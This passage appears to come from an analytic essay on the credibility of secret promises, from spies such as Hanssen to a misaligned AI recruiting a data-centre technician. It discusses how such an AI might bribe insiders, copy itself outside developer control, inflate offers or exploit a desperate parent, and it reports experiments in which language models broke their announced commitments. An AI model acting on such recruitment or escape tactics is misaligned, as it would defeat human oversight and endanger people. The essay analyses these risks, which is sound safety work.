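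In ordinary escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it when the recruit has done the job. The KGB called Hanssen's account escrow, but the money was in a Soviet state bank, which was hardly independent of the KGB. Hanssen was right to treat the deposit as another promise from the KGB.

Andrew Samuel and Ajit Mishra (2012) point out in *Corruption and hold-up* that an official can take a bribe for a licence and then not grant it. Paying in advance therefore only moves the risk from the recruit to the promiser. Firms often get around this by using a middleman, who can vouch for both sides. A middleman who arranges many such deals would lose business by letting clients cheat each other, though one who knows their secrets can also blackmail them.

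A recruit who isn't paid can threaten to expose the crime he shares with whoever promised the money. If exposure would cost a company executive the equivalent of $2 million in fines, lost income and time in prison, and leaving the recruit unpaid would raise the chance of exposure by ten percentage points, then not paying costs the executive $200,000 on average. A promise of up to that amount is therefore self-enforcing even when v is zero. The threat is weaker against a foreign state. An intelligence officer with diplomatic immunity usually risks only expulsion, while Hanssen risked execution, so a threat from him to go to the FBI over a missed payment would have had little credibility.

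Reputation allows people outside the deal to punish a broken promise. A service that cheats one recruit may lose others, but only if they hear of it, and secrecy makes that unlikely.

### Credibility against invisibility

If a bare promise is hard to believe, and everything that makes it believable leaves evidence, then no reward can be both fully credible and fully invisible. This claim can be tested by checking whether each way of making a promise believable does leave evidence.

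| Device | Record or witness it tends to create | Would automated vetting pick it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Messages, meetings and handovers | No |
| Part payment | Cash, gifts or deposits | Sometimes, if the money reaches the recruit's accounts |
| Escrow | An account, and someone who controls it | Not an account in Moscow |
| Guarantor | A third person who knows the terms | No |
| Legal business | Contracts and invoices that look ordinary | Rarely |
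| Shared guilt | Proof that each side can use against the other | No |
| Reputation | Accounts of how the promiser treated earlier recruits | No |

The claim holds well for most of the list. Pluta counted 27 letters from Hanssen to Moscow, 33 packages left for him and 22 that he left in return. The FBI recovered Hanssen's fingerprints from the wrapping of one of the packages, and found letters between him and the SVR on a memory card in his briefcase. It knew about the Moscow deposits from KGB files it had obtained. Tai Shen Kuo, the middleman between Chinese intelligence and two Pentagon officials, later testified against one of the officials, James Fondren.

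However, most of this evidence is not financial, or not in the recruit's name, so continuous vetting can miss a credible promise. Such a promise is much harder to hide from a counterintelligence service with informers, search warrants and access to the other side's files.

Legal business is a partial counterexample. It creates plenty of records, but they have an innocent explanation and existed before anyone proposed a corrupt deal. JPMorgan's bankers and the officials whose children they hired could punish each other by taking their business elsewhere. An investigator would have learned nothing about the favours from the bank's ordinary contracts.

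A state's reputation can also make a secret promise more believable without adding evidence about the new recruit. States keep most of their rewards to spies secret, but they can publicly honour people who are already exposed. In August 2024 President Putin went to a Moscow airport to greet Vadim Krasikov, whom Germany had released in a prisoner exchange. A Berlin court had convicted Krasikov of a murder that it said the Russian state had ordered. Observers could infer that Russia tries to get its people back. The inference is weaker for foreign recruits, since the Kremlin acknowledged that Krasikov belonged to its own security service.

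Shared ideology and long friendship are the best candidates for making a promise credible without a record. A promiser who shares the recruit's cause, or has known the recruit for thirty years, may want to pay even with nothing more to gain. The recruit's trust rests on what happened before the deal. Ben-Ami Kadish, the Army engineer who gave documents to Israel out of loyalty, may be an example, since there are hints that someone looked after him in retirement. But nobody has shown that he was promised anything, so any help may equally have been an unexpected kindness.

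Hanssen also claimed to act from loyalty. In March 2000 he described himself as "insanely loyal" and said he had chosen his course at 14, after reading a book by Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow. But Philby's memoir came out in 1968, when Hanssen was in his twenties, so such claims should be treated with caution. Whatever loyalty he felt did not make him believe the promise of $800,000. Loyalty can reduce the reward a recruit needs without making a promised reward more credible.

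Friendship can also leave evidence. In 1991 Hanssen suggested that the KGB try to recruit a friend he had known since his teens, a military officer. Prosecutors later listed his choice of that friend among the clues that identified him.

The trade-off is therefore strongest between strangers, such as anonymous online handlers and their recruits, who have no shared past on which to base trust. Prevention can also target this trade-off. In *Making corrupt deals*, Lambsdorff (2009) asks how to raise the cost of striking a corrupt bargain. According to a review of the book that contains the chapter, Lambsdorff wants reform to make the partners more likely to betray each other.

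### Promises by people who want to rule

The largest promises usually come from people who cannot yet keep them. A rebel leader may offer land or a ministry, but has neither to give until the rebellion succeeds.

In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein compared four rebel organisations in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. He argued that groups with money, from natural resources or a foreign sponsor, can reward recruits at once and so attract people who want quick gains. Groups without money have to promise rewards that will come after victory. Recruits believe such promises mainly when they share an ethnic, religious or ideological bond with the leaders. People who join for these later rewards tend to be more committed, and Weinstein calls them "investors". His main example is Uganda's National Resistance Army, which began with very little and took power in 1986.

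Four organisations are a small sample, but the argument adds a selection effect to the two-step game. People who doubt the promiser or need money soon will refuse a promise of future reward, while those who accept are likely to care about the cause anyway. Few people would therefore accept a promise from someone who doesn't share their cause and has no cash to offer.

A leader may need old supporters less after victory, so belief in the cause does not guarantee that they will be paid. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2008), treats the temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. In Myerson's model, an absolute leader whom no third party can judge can credibly recruit only limited support. The leader does better by organising supporters into a court, a group that could bring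 him down.

The court works because its members learn how the leader treats each of them. If he cheats one, the others conclude that they may be next and stop supporting him against his rivals. Suppose each supporter's future help is worth $50,000 a year to the leader, with the same discount factor of 0.9. Cheating one isolated supporter costs him $450,000 in lost help. If twenty supporters would desert together, cheating one costs him $9 million, so he can credibly promise each of them far more. A leader who wants to recruit widely therefore has reason to give his followers power over him.

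A court that exists only on paper would not achieve this. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. Quisling depended on German troops and had no such means in April 1940, so Berlin could discard him without fearing retaliation.

Secret recruits are in a weak position for the same reason. Good security keeps them from knowing one another, so if the leader cheats one of them, the rest never find out. A technician who had secretly opened one door for the winner, whether a general or an AI, would have no fellow supporters to warn. The technician would also have no troops to withdraw, unlike a commander who had brought a division over to the new regime.

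## Would a misaligned AI have reason to keep its promise?

A misaligned AI that took control might have no rivals to fear, whereas a general who cheats a secret helper may still have some. This applies particularly if the AI had become a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Whether it then paid a technician who had helped it would depend on its goals and how it reasoned.

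Most writing on this question is about a much larger bargain, in which humanity lets an AI grow powerful and the AI gives people a share of the future in return. Much of the reasoning also applies to an AI's promise of $1 million to one technician, though the smaller reward makes a difference.

### Why a dominant AI might not pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people should not make deals that depend on a superintelligence keeping its word. They make this argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

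People often honour a promise even after the other side has done its part and has nothing more to offer. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to a shortcut in evolution. A reputation for honesty brings benefits only in the distant future, and natural selection could not easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. It produced a general distaste for cheating instead. Developers make AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its results in training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would find the same shortcut. A capable AI could keep promises whenever that was useful, without caring about promises as such.

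This is a good argument that intelligence does not require honour. It is weaker evidence that an AI would lack honour, because developers train models on human writing, which is full of people keeping their word, and then train many of them to be honest. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this kind of reason. They expect the habit to fail, or to turn into something strange, as an AI becomes far more capable, though nobody can yet test that prediction on a superintelligence. They compare this to the human appetite, which evolved to keep people fed and now leads them to eat ice cream.

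Humans, too, often break their promises when one side is much more powerful than the other. Yudkowsky and Soares point to European colonists who broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist, although they note that some colonists mostly kept their word and that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. They also mention Mir Jafar, an army commander whom the East India Company helped to become ruler of Bengal in 1757, after which the Company became the real power there.

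Mir Jafar did get his throne. The Company still needed a local ruler, but it replaced him in 1760 after he fell behind on his payments to it. A Calcutta merchant called Omichund, who knew about the plot, had demanded a share of the spoils for keeping quiet. Robert Clive, the Company's commander, showed him a fake treaty that promised him one. Omichund learned that he would get nothing after the Company's victory, when it no longer needed his silence.

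A promiser with no sense of honour may still keep a promise to avoid punishment or get more help. A superintelligence in control of the world would have neither reason. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the colonists as playing the last round of a game, when a player can cheat without suffering for it later. In the formula for self-enforcing promises, v, the value of future cooperation, is then zero.

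The AI might try to bind itself before it reached that point. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a developer who has two months before a reckless competitor finishes a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the developer's AI. The developer and its AI would both gain from a deal in which the developer releases the AI and the AI treats people well. But even if the AI could sincerely commit itself, the developer could not distinguish it from one that was lying or mistaken about what it would do later.

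They compare the developer to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should buy only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. If sellers can spot a naive buyer, the odds get worse, because a seller who has both kinds will offer a broken one. The AI could offer the developer tools for inspecting its mind, but then the developer would have to trust the tools.

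### Promises that a successor would have to keep

The AI that makes a promise may not be the one that must keep it. In the five years before the technician's reward falls due, the developer might retrain or replace the AI, or the AI might improve itself into something very different. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest treating the smarter version as a different person, and point out that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. The weaker AI might be sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would not show whether its successor would keep the promise.

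In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider whether a weaker AI could expect a later one to repay its help. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developer. An early schemer, too weak to take control itself, might help a later AI in the hope of a reward. It would be repaid only if the later AI were misaligned, took control and thought it rational to repay the help. Stastny and colleagues guess that this is generally a worse prospect than a deal with people, because the two AIs cannot agree on terms in advance. They hesitantly compare the early schemer to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, and write that such traitors have a "mixed historical track record".

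A human recruit can agree on terms with the AI that makes the promise, but not with a successor that does not exist yet. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI or one of its successors ends up able to pay, a 50% chance that this later AI knows about the promise, and a 50% chance that it then decides to honour it. These three numbers are invented, but payment requires all three conditions, so the chances multiply. The technician's overall chance of payment is 5%, compared with the roughly 34% needed in the earlier example to accept $1 million in five years.

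An AI could try to build a successor that would keep the promises it had made. It would have to make a more capable AI want what its maker wants, a problem its own developer had failed to solve, and it would have to do so in secret and with less feedback. Stastny and colleagues therefore doubt that an early schemer could rely on this.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Some decision theorists think that even an AI without honour or fear can gain by paying for a favour it has already received. Their favourite example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver offers a traveller stranded in the desert a lift to town in return for money on arrival. The driver is good at reading people and will leave behind anyone who would not pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who reasons that way will probably be left in the desert.

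Suppose the fare is $1,000 and being left behind is as bad as losing $1 million, the value that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives to the risk of dying. The traveller's average loss then depends on how well the driver judges character.

| How often the driver judges correctly | Average loss of a traveller who would pay | Average loss of a traveller who would not |
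|---|---|---|
| 99% | $10,990 | $990,000 |
| 60% | $400,600 | $600,000 |
| 50% (pure guesswork) | $500,500 | $500,000 |

A traveller does better by being the kind of person who pays if the driver can predict this noticeably better than by guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares built a theory around such cases in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure, both in its own action and in anyone else's prediction of it. The traveller therefore pays in town, because the driver in the desert would have foreseen a decision not to pay. Under the older causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause, so the traveller keeps the money. Even so, a causal reasoner who knew about the problem beforehand would want to commit to paying.

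An AI that reasoned in the first way could repay an old favour even if it had no conscience, no court could force it to, and it expected no further dealings with the recruit. Some people therefore hope that even an AI with alien goals would leave humanity something. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues that they have overlooked a condition. The traveller has a reason to pay only because the driver's choice depended on whether the traveller really would.

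He illustrates this with two boxes. One contains $1,000 and the other contains either $1 million or nothing. If someone put in the million only after predicting that the player would leave the $1,000 behind, the player should leave it behind, even if such predictions are right only slightly more than half the time. If the contents did not depend on a prediction, the same player should take both boxes. An agent of this kind wants the money and does not value cooperation for its own sake.

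In the data centre, the AI is the traveller and the technician is the driver. Let V be what the access is worth to the AI and R the promised reward. Let h be the chance that the technician accepts an honest promise, and f the chance that the technician accepts a false one. An AI that would pay gains h(V − R) on average, and an AI that would not pay gains fV. Being honest is the better policy only if

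h(V − R) > fV, which is the same as f/h < 1 − R/V.

If the access is worth $3 million and the reward is $1 million, honesty is the AI's better policy only if the technician accepts false promises less than two-thirds as often as honest ones. If the access is worth $3 billion, a very slight ability to tell them apart is enough, because the reward is so small by comparison. But if false promises are exactly as convincing as honest ones, f equals h, and honesty is never the better policy, however small the reward. This is the case with a technician who believes every offer, and with one who decides by tossing a coin. A superintelligence that wanted to lie would presumably be very convincing.

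Accepting the deal as a reasonable gamble does not give the AI a reason to keep its promise. Soares imagines someone who takes a rough look at an AI's code, estimates a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe, and releases the AI because a quarter of the universe on average beats the alternatives. That person would release a treacherous AI on the same grounds, so the AI loses nothing by being treacherous.

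### FairBot and the need to read minds

The theory works much better between computer programs, which can sometimes read each other completely. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the supplement's version, two prisoners each face two years in jail. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). Informing takes a year off the informer's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they serve three years each instead of two.

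Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma is a program that receives the other's source code before choosing. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would both cooperate, but Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier design called FairBot, which uses the standard axioms of arithmetic to look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

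Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. The argument has four steps, in which S is the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. If a proof of S exists, each program will find it, learn that the other cooperates, and so cooperate itself. S would then be true.
2. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 1, since it follows from the two programs' code.
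3. According to Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms prove "if a proof of S exists, then S is true", they also prove S.
4. A proof of S therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

No opponent can take advantage of FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will cooperate too. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Critch extended the result to programs with limited computing power, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

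FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, although it could defect without penalty. Barász and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A technician who would open the door for a false promise as readily as for a true one is in the same position as CooperateBot.

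All of this depends on being able to read the other party's code. A FairBot that received only its opponent's assurances would have no proof that the opponent would cooperate, so it would defect. The technician sees only messages on a screen. The developer has every number inside the model but cannot yet work out from them how it will treat a debt in five years, let alone how its successor will. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two superintelligences might be able to bind each other in this way, but that people could not take part.

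Partly understanding an AI's mind may not be enough to trust its promises. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that people don't understand, and keeps its word only to those who can read the password. The AI would look mostly trustworthy to people but would cheat them. He adds that anyone able to rule out such tricks could probably build a safe AI and would have no need to bargain with a dangerous one.

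Noosphere89 (2022), in a pseudonymous reply in *Logical Decision Theories*, is more hopeful and thinks that people could get enough information out of an AI to avoid being fooled without understanding it completely. The inequality above partly supports this, since it requires only that false promises succeed somewhat less often than honest ones. But the tools for reading a model would belong to its developer, and a technician dealing with the AI without the developer's knowledge could not easily ask to use them.

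### Small rewards from vast resources

Carl Shulman, who researches AI risk, discussed what a misaligned AI could offer governments for their help in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An AI that had escaped its developer's control might offer advanced technology to countries that were behind in the AI race, in exchange for server farms and workers to build robots. Shulman accepted that there would be trust issues, but said the AI could hand over some things with "verifiable immediate benefits" and warn each government that another might take the deal.

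The host, Dwarkesh Patel, hoped that no government would be so stupid. Shulman replied by listing arguments the AI could use. One was that it had nothing against giving its helpers a better deal afterwards, which "wouldn't be that costly". Shulman was describing how much the AI would give up by keeping its promise and how persuasive the argument might sound. He did not predict that the AI would keep its promise, and he had said earlier that people would find it hard to know whether its promises were true.

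He also recalled that the Spanish gradually subjugated the local peoples who had joined the conquistadors against the Aztec empire. The Spanish crown did give Tlaxcala, the conquistadors' most important ally, privileges that included some self-government, though colonial officials did not always respect them.

Shulman is right that keeping the promise would cost the AI little. An AI that controlled an economy producing $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than today's world output, could pay a thousand recruits $1 million each with 0.001% of one year's output.

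A commenter on Soares's post made a similar point about humanity as a whole. The commenter agreed that decision theory gives people no claim to a large part of the universe, but thought misaligned AIs might well spend a tiny fraction of their resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living people want. The commenter did not find this very reassuring, because the same AIs might kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict while taking power.

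Soares had tried to deal with tiny fractions in the post itself. A star system is a minute part of the reachable universe, but an AI that wants paperclips can turn it into a great many of them. Purely as a trade, the AI should give up a star system only if the chance that the human's choice depended on its later behaviour is at least as large as the fraction it gives up. Soares puts the evidence needed to rule out a chance that large at about 75 coin tosses, or odds of one in 38 billion trillion. He thinks a superintelligence could become that certain by studying how the human made the decision, especially if the human had plainly looked in the wrong place. He concedes that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star.

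The technician's $1 million is one hundred-millionth of a year's output in the $100 trillion economy. Even though the payment is so small, the AI would need only about 27 bits of evidence that the technician could not tell a true promise from a false one to be sure that paying was pointless. The messages alone would probably provide that much evidence, so the technician has little reason to hope that trade would motivate the AI to pay.

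The remaining hope is that the AI cares slightly about people or about keeping its word. Concern too weak to make it spare a galaxy might still be enough to make it pay $1 million. But the promise gives the technician a reason to help only if the AI would treat its helpers better than other people. If it cared slightly about everyone, the technician would get a share without helping.

### Siding with AIs against an alien regime

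In an online exchange with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, one commenter argued that an AI might keep such a promise. The commenter imagined living under an alien species that was building AI systems and was about as good as present-day humanity at coordinating and keeping its word. In that position, the commenter would probably side with the AIs, expecting a "decent shot" at a reward. Individual aliens might sincerely want to reward a loyal subject, but their society would probably fail to do so.

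Barnett asked why this should hold only in an imaginary alien regime. If AIs would reward people who helped them there, they could also trade with people on Earth under ordinary law. They might sell their labour, own property and rise to senior jobs, while humans retired in great wealth and slowly lost influence. He said that people who expect an AI catastrophe tend to dismiss this outcome because they think AIs would have no reason to cooperate with humans they could wipe out.

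Another participant answered that an AI content with moderate power is hard to distinguish from one that wants to take over, particularly early on, when people could still stop it. An AI that wants to take over might keep its short-term promises while human institutions could constrain it, then abandon the rest.

Barnett's challenge is a problem for anyone who believes that AIs would reward their collaborators but would never keep a bargain with humanity. The two beliefs can be reconciled, since looking after a few collaborators would take far fewer resources than sharing the world with eight billion people. But the commenter who began the exchange gave no mechanism that would make an AI reward its collaborators, and was comparing the AIs with unreliable aliens. Thinking that a government probably wouldn't return a favour gives a recruit no reason to expect that an AI would.

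### Goods that the other side can check at once

Several researchers, including Stastny and colleagues, have proposed that developers make deals with early misaligned AIs, for example by paying them to reveal that they are misaligned. The developer also has to decide how far to trust the AI, which depends mainly on what the AI is selling.

In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026), Alexa Pan argues that people underrate the problem of whether an AI's promises are credible. A developer should discount anything it cannot verify soon, such as a promise not to attempt a takeover, according to how credible the AI is. It need not discount evidence it can test immediately, such as a harmless-looking prompt that reliably makes other copies of the model misbehave, an example from Lukas Finnveden, also at Redwood. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned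 AIs*, Finnveden writes that people and AIs with a chance of taking over both find it hard to make credible promises.

Even an honest AI may be unable to make promises that bind its copies. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) asks whether a deal made in one running conversation would bind the AI in any of the others. A technician who opens a door for one copy of a model could face the same problem when asking another copy for the reward.

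Recruits can apply the same discount as developers. Finished software that works is worth the same to the technician in the earlier example whether or not the AI that wrote it is honest. At a 5% chance of payment, $1 million in five years is worth less than $30,000 today to the technician, so $50,000 worth of finished work would be a better offer. But good work now, like any part payment, would not prove that the AI meant to pay the $1 million.

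Stastny and colleagues suggest one reason why an AI might keep even a promise that a developer cannot check for years. If people will pay the AI only if they are still in control, it has a reason to keep them in control. The technician's bargain creates the opposite incentive, because the technician, like Quisling, would want the side that made the promise to win. But once the AI had won, it would have no reason to pay.

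### While the AI still needs people

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for an AI that nobody can punish and that needs nobody's help. An AI that still relies on people to run power stations, repair servers and carry hardware could have good reason to pay, regardless of its views on honour or decision theory. It may need the same technician again next month, and a recruit it has cheated might go to the developer, who could shut it down. If exposure could stop the AI from achieving any of its goals, even a large reward would be worth paying to reduce that risk.

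This reason to keep a promise lasts only while the AI depends on people. If each year there is a 30% chance that the AI stops needing them, the chance that it still needs them is 70% after one year but only 17% after five. In the earlier example, this would cut the largest self-enforcing promise from $450,000 to about $85,000. The AI would therefore have a much better reason to keep a promise of modest help next month than a promise of a fortune in five years.

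The recruit's own help may shorten this period. If the technician replaces a faulty cable, the AI will need someone to replace the next one. But if the technician lets the AI copy itself to computers outside the developer's control, the developer can no longer simply switch it off, and the technician's threat to confess becomes much less effective. The favours worth most to the AI are therefore among the least likely to earn a deferred reward.

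An AI could also make its promises more credible by introducing its recruits to one another, much as Myerson's leader gathers supporters into a court. But each introduction would create another witness who could report it to the developer.

A government that accepted the kind of deal Shulman described would have more leverage than any of them. If it housed the AI's servers, it could cut off their electricity when a payment was late, at least until the AI had robots to guard the power supply or copies running in another country.

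## Would a recruit believe the AI?

An AI could recruit someone with a promise it would never keep. A technician who trusts a misaligned AI gives it the same help whether or not it really has reasons to pay.

The AI may also need only one person to believe it. Suppose 300 people can give it the access it wants, and each has a 1% chance of believing its offer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one believes it is about 95%, although any of the others could report the offer.

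### What the recruit has to believe

Let s be the chance, as the recruit judges it, that the AI will ever be able to pay, and h the chance that it would then choose to. (This is not the h in the inequality about Parfit's hitchhiker.) Let D be the discount for delay and R the reward. A recruit who weighs the offer coolly accepts if

s × h × D × R > the expected cost of helping.

The promise's credibility is s × h. Suppose the AI promises a technician $10 million in a little over three years. The technician thinks the AI has a 10% chance of gaining enough power to pay (s) and, if it does, a 5% chance of paying (h). A dollar paid then is worth 70 cents to the technician today. The offer is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.7 × $10 million, or $35,000. Helping carries a 20% risk of getting caught, which would cost the technician the equivalent of $2 million in prison time and lost earnings. The expected cost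 is $400,000, so the technician refuses.

With the other numbers unchanged, the technician would accept only if h were at least about 0.57, which means thinking that a victorious AI would more likely than not remember the debt and pay it. Doubt about whether the AI will succeed can also be enough to make the technician refuse. If s were 5% instead of 10%, the offer would be worth only $350,000 even to someone certain that the AI would pay if it could.

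All of these numbers are beliefs, and a persuasive AI could try to change any of them, including the 20%. A technician who felt sure of never being caught would expect to lose almost nothing, so $35,000 would be plenty. Disbelief in the reward doesn't guarantee a refusal either, since Robert Hanssen didn't believe in Moscow's $800,000 and kept spying anyway. But the $400,000 counts only what the technician would personally lose if caught. Anyone who worries about what the AI would do with the access has a further reason to refuse.

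### Why a bigger promise should not help

It costs the AI nothing to promise more. At the technician's original estimates, $10 million is too little, but $115 million would have an expected value of just over $400,000. If the technician's estimate of h were a hundred times lower, the AI could offer $11.5 billion. An AI with no money and no intention of paying can therefore always persuade a recruit who settles on the probabilities first and then multiplies them by the sum promised.

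Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal declines, and the mugger raises the offer to ten times. Pascal says the chance of the mugger keeping his promise is one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds ten livres, and Pascal still refuses because he thinks he might have a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of seeing 20,000.

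Pascal's defence is to trust larger promises less. The last column of the table applies this to the technician, with h falling in inverse proportion to the reward, from 5% for $10 million to 0.05% for $1 billion.

| Promised reward | Value to the technician if h stays at 5% | Value if h falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| $100 million | $350,000 | $35,000 |
| $1 billion | $3.5 million | $35,000 |

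There is good reason to discount promises in this way. An honest promiser offers only what it expects to be able and willing to pay, while a liar can name any figure, so liars will make a larger share of huge offers than of modest ones. An offer that rises whenever the recruit says no is an especially bad sign, because the promiser is evidently choosing the figure to overcome resistance.

The defence is somewhat weaker against an AI than against a human stranger. A stranger who offers $1 billion almost certainly doesn't have it. An AI that controlled the world economy could pay $1 billion nearly as easily as $10 million, so a technician who takes the idea of a takeover seriously has less reason to lower s as the offer grows.

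The technician may also value each extra dollar less as their wealth grows. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Suppose the technician's savings and future earnings come to $2.5 million. Losing $2 million would leave a fifth of that, the same as halving it about 2.3 times, so a 20% chance of the loss is as bad as 0.46 of a halving. The reward counts for only 0.35% of its full value (s × h × D), so to offset that risk, it would have to double the technician's wealth about 133 times, to roughly 10⁴⁶ dollars, while the world economy produces about 10¹⁴ dollars a year.

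Bostrom's mugger gets round both defences. He claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely he is to use them to keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because he gives a single figure for every promise, he can no longer trust the larger ones less. The mugger also switches from offering money to offering happy days of life. Pascal has already agreed that 2,000 such days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, so extra days don't become less valuable to him as they add up. He values his wallet at one happy day. A promise of 1,000 quadrillion days has an expected value of 100 days, so he hands the wallet over.

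Few people reason like this Pascal, but some value each additional unit of certain things as much as the last. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* appeals to humanity's long-term future instead of private gain. An AI could make the same appeal to a technician who thinks that saving twice as many future lives is always twice as good. It could claim that opening one door would save trillions of them.

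A parent with a dying child is harder to protect, because neither defence helps much. The AI doesn't have to keep raising its offer, since one cure is enough, and the parent may value that cure above any amount of money. A parent who had run out of treatments might open the door even if they thought the AI had only a half-percent chance of delivering the cure.

### How AI models treat their own announcements

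A recruit who wanted a realistic figure for h might look at how AI models behave now. The closest experiments measure whether models do what they have announced, which is a simpler question than whether a model would repay a favour years later.

One of the games in these experiments, the Diner's Dilemma, shows the temptation to break a promise. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead, compared with $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But if one diner announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one while the others keep their word, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

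Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games of this kind. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. Most of the models' written reasoning showed little or no sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise.

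In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the same group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, then let models write their own announcements. Five copies of a model played ten rounds together, each writing a private plan before it announced anything. How often models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but broke 61.9% of them in another, and Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, the models had usually written the false announcement into their private plans.

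Some false announcements helped the other players rather than betraying them. In the Diner's Dilemma, the copies of Llama broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left all five better off. The copies of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of theirs, but they ordered the expensive dish and did worse. All of Claude's first-round announcements were false, but only 6% were in the second round and 12–28% after that.

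These rates are not estimates of h, because the prompts told the models to maximise their own payout and the other players had given up nothing in return for the announcement. In the nine-model experiment, the researchers wrote the announcement themselves. A model might be much more or much less likely to honour a debt to someone who had risked prison for it. Shi and colleagues warn against citing the rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

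If the same model can be perfectly honest in one game and break most of its announcements in another, its record in small dealings gives a recruit a poor guide to how it will treat a large debt. If an AI had promptly paid a technician for three small favours, that would be only weak evidence that it would pay the fortune it had promised for the fourth.

### How far people trust a machine's word

GPT-5.2 misled its own copies in almost every round of the Diner's Dilemma, but it was a reliable partner for people in another experiment. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against the model and the rest against one another. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

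People who could not chat with the model cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the game raised that to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. Cooperation was about eight percentage points lower with a human partner and the same chances to talk, though that gap was no longer clear in the last few games. Trust in the model was justified, because it began at least nine games out of ten by cooperating and seldom defected first.

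A short conversation can thus make people willing to rely on an AI. But players in the game could retaliate in the next round if the model cheated them, so it stood to lose by cheating. The technician would lack that protection, having done one large favour before receiving the reward.

The effect of a promise can depend on who makes it. In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) played 162 people in Pisa recorded or spoken messages, with the same words and voice, from one of three partners: an actress, a lifelike robot or a computer in a box. Each person could take €5 and leave, or trust the partner. If the partner then rolled a die, the person received €10 on average, but a partner who refused to roll kept €14 and gave nothing. Trusting therefore earned more than leaving, on average, if the partner was more likely than not to roll.

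Some messages contained a promise to roll and others only vague encouragement. Across all participants, the promise made no clear difference for any of the three partners, but it did matter among people who rated their partner as fairly humanlike.

| Partner, as seen by people who rated it humanlike | Share who trusted it after vague encouragement | Share who trusted it after a promise |
|---|---|---|
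| Actress | 53% | 86% |
| Lifelike robot | 85% | 100% |
| Computer in a box | 80% | 79% |

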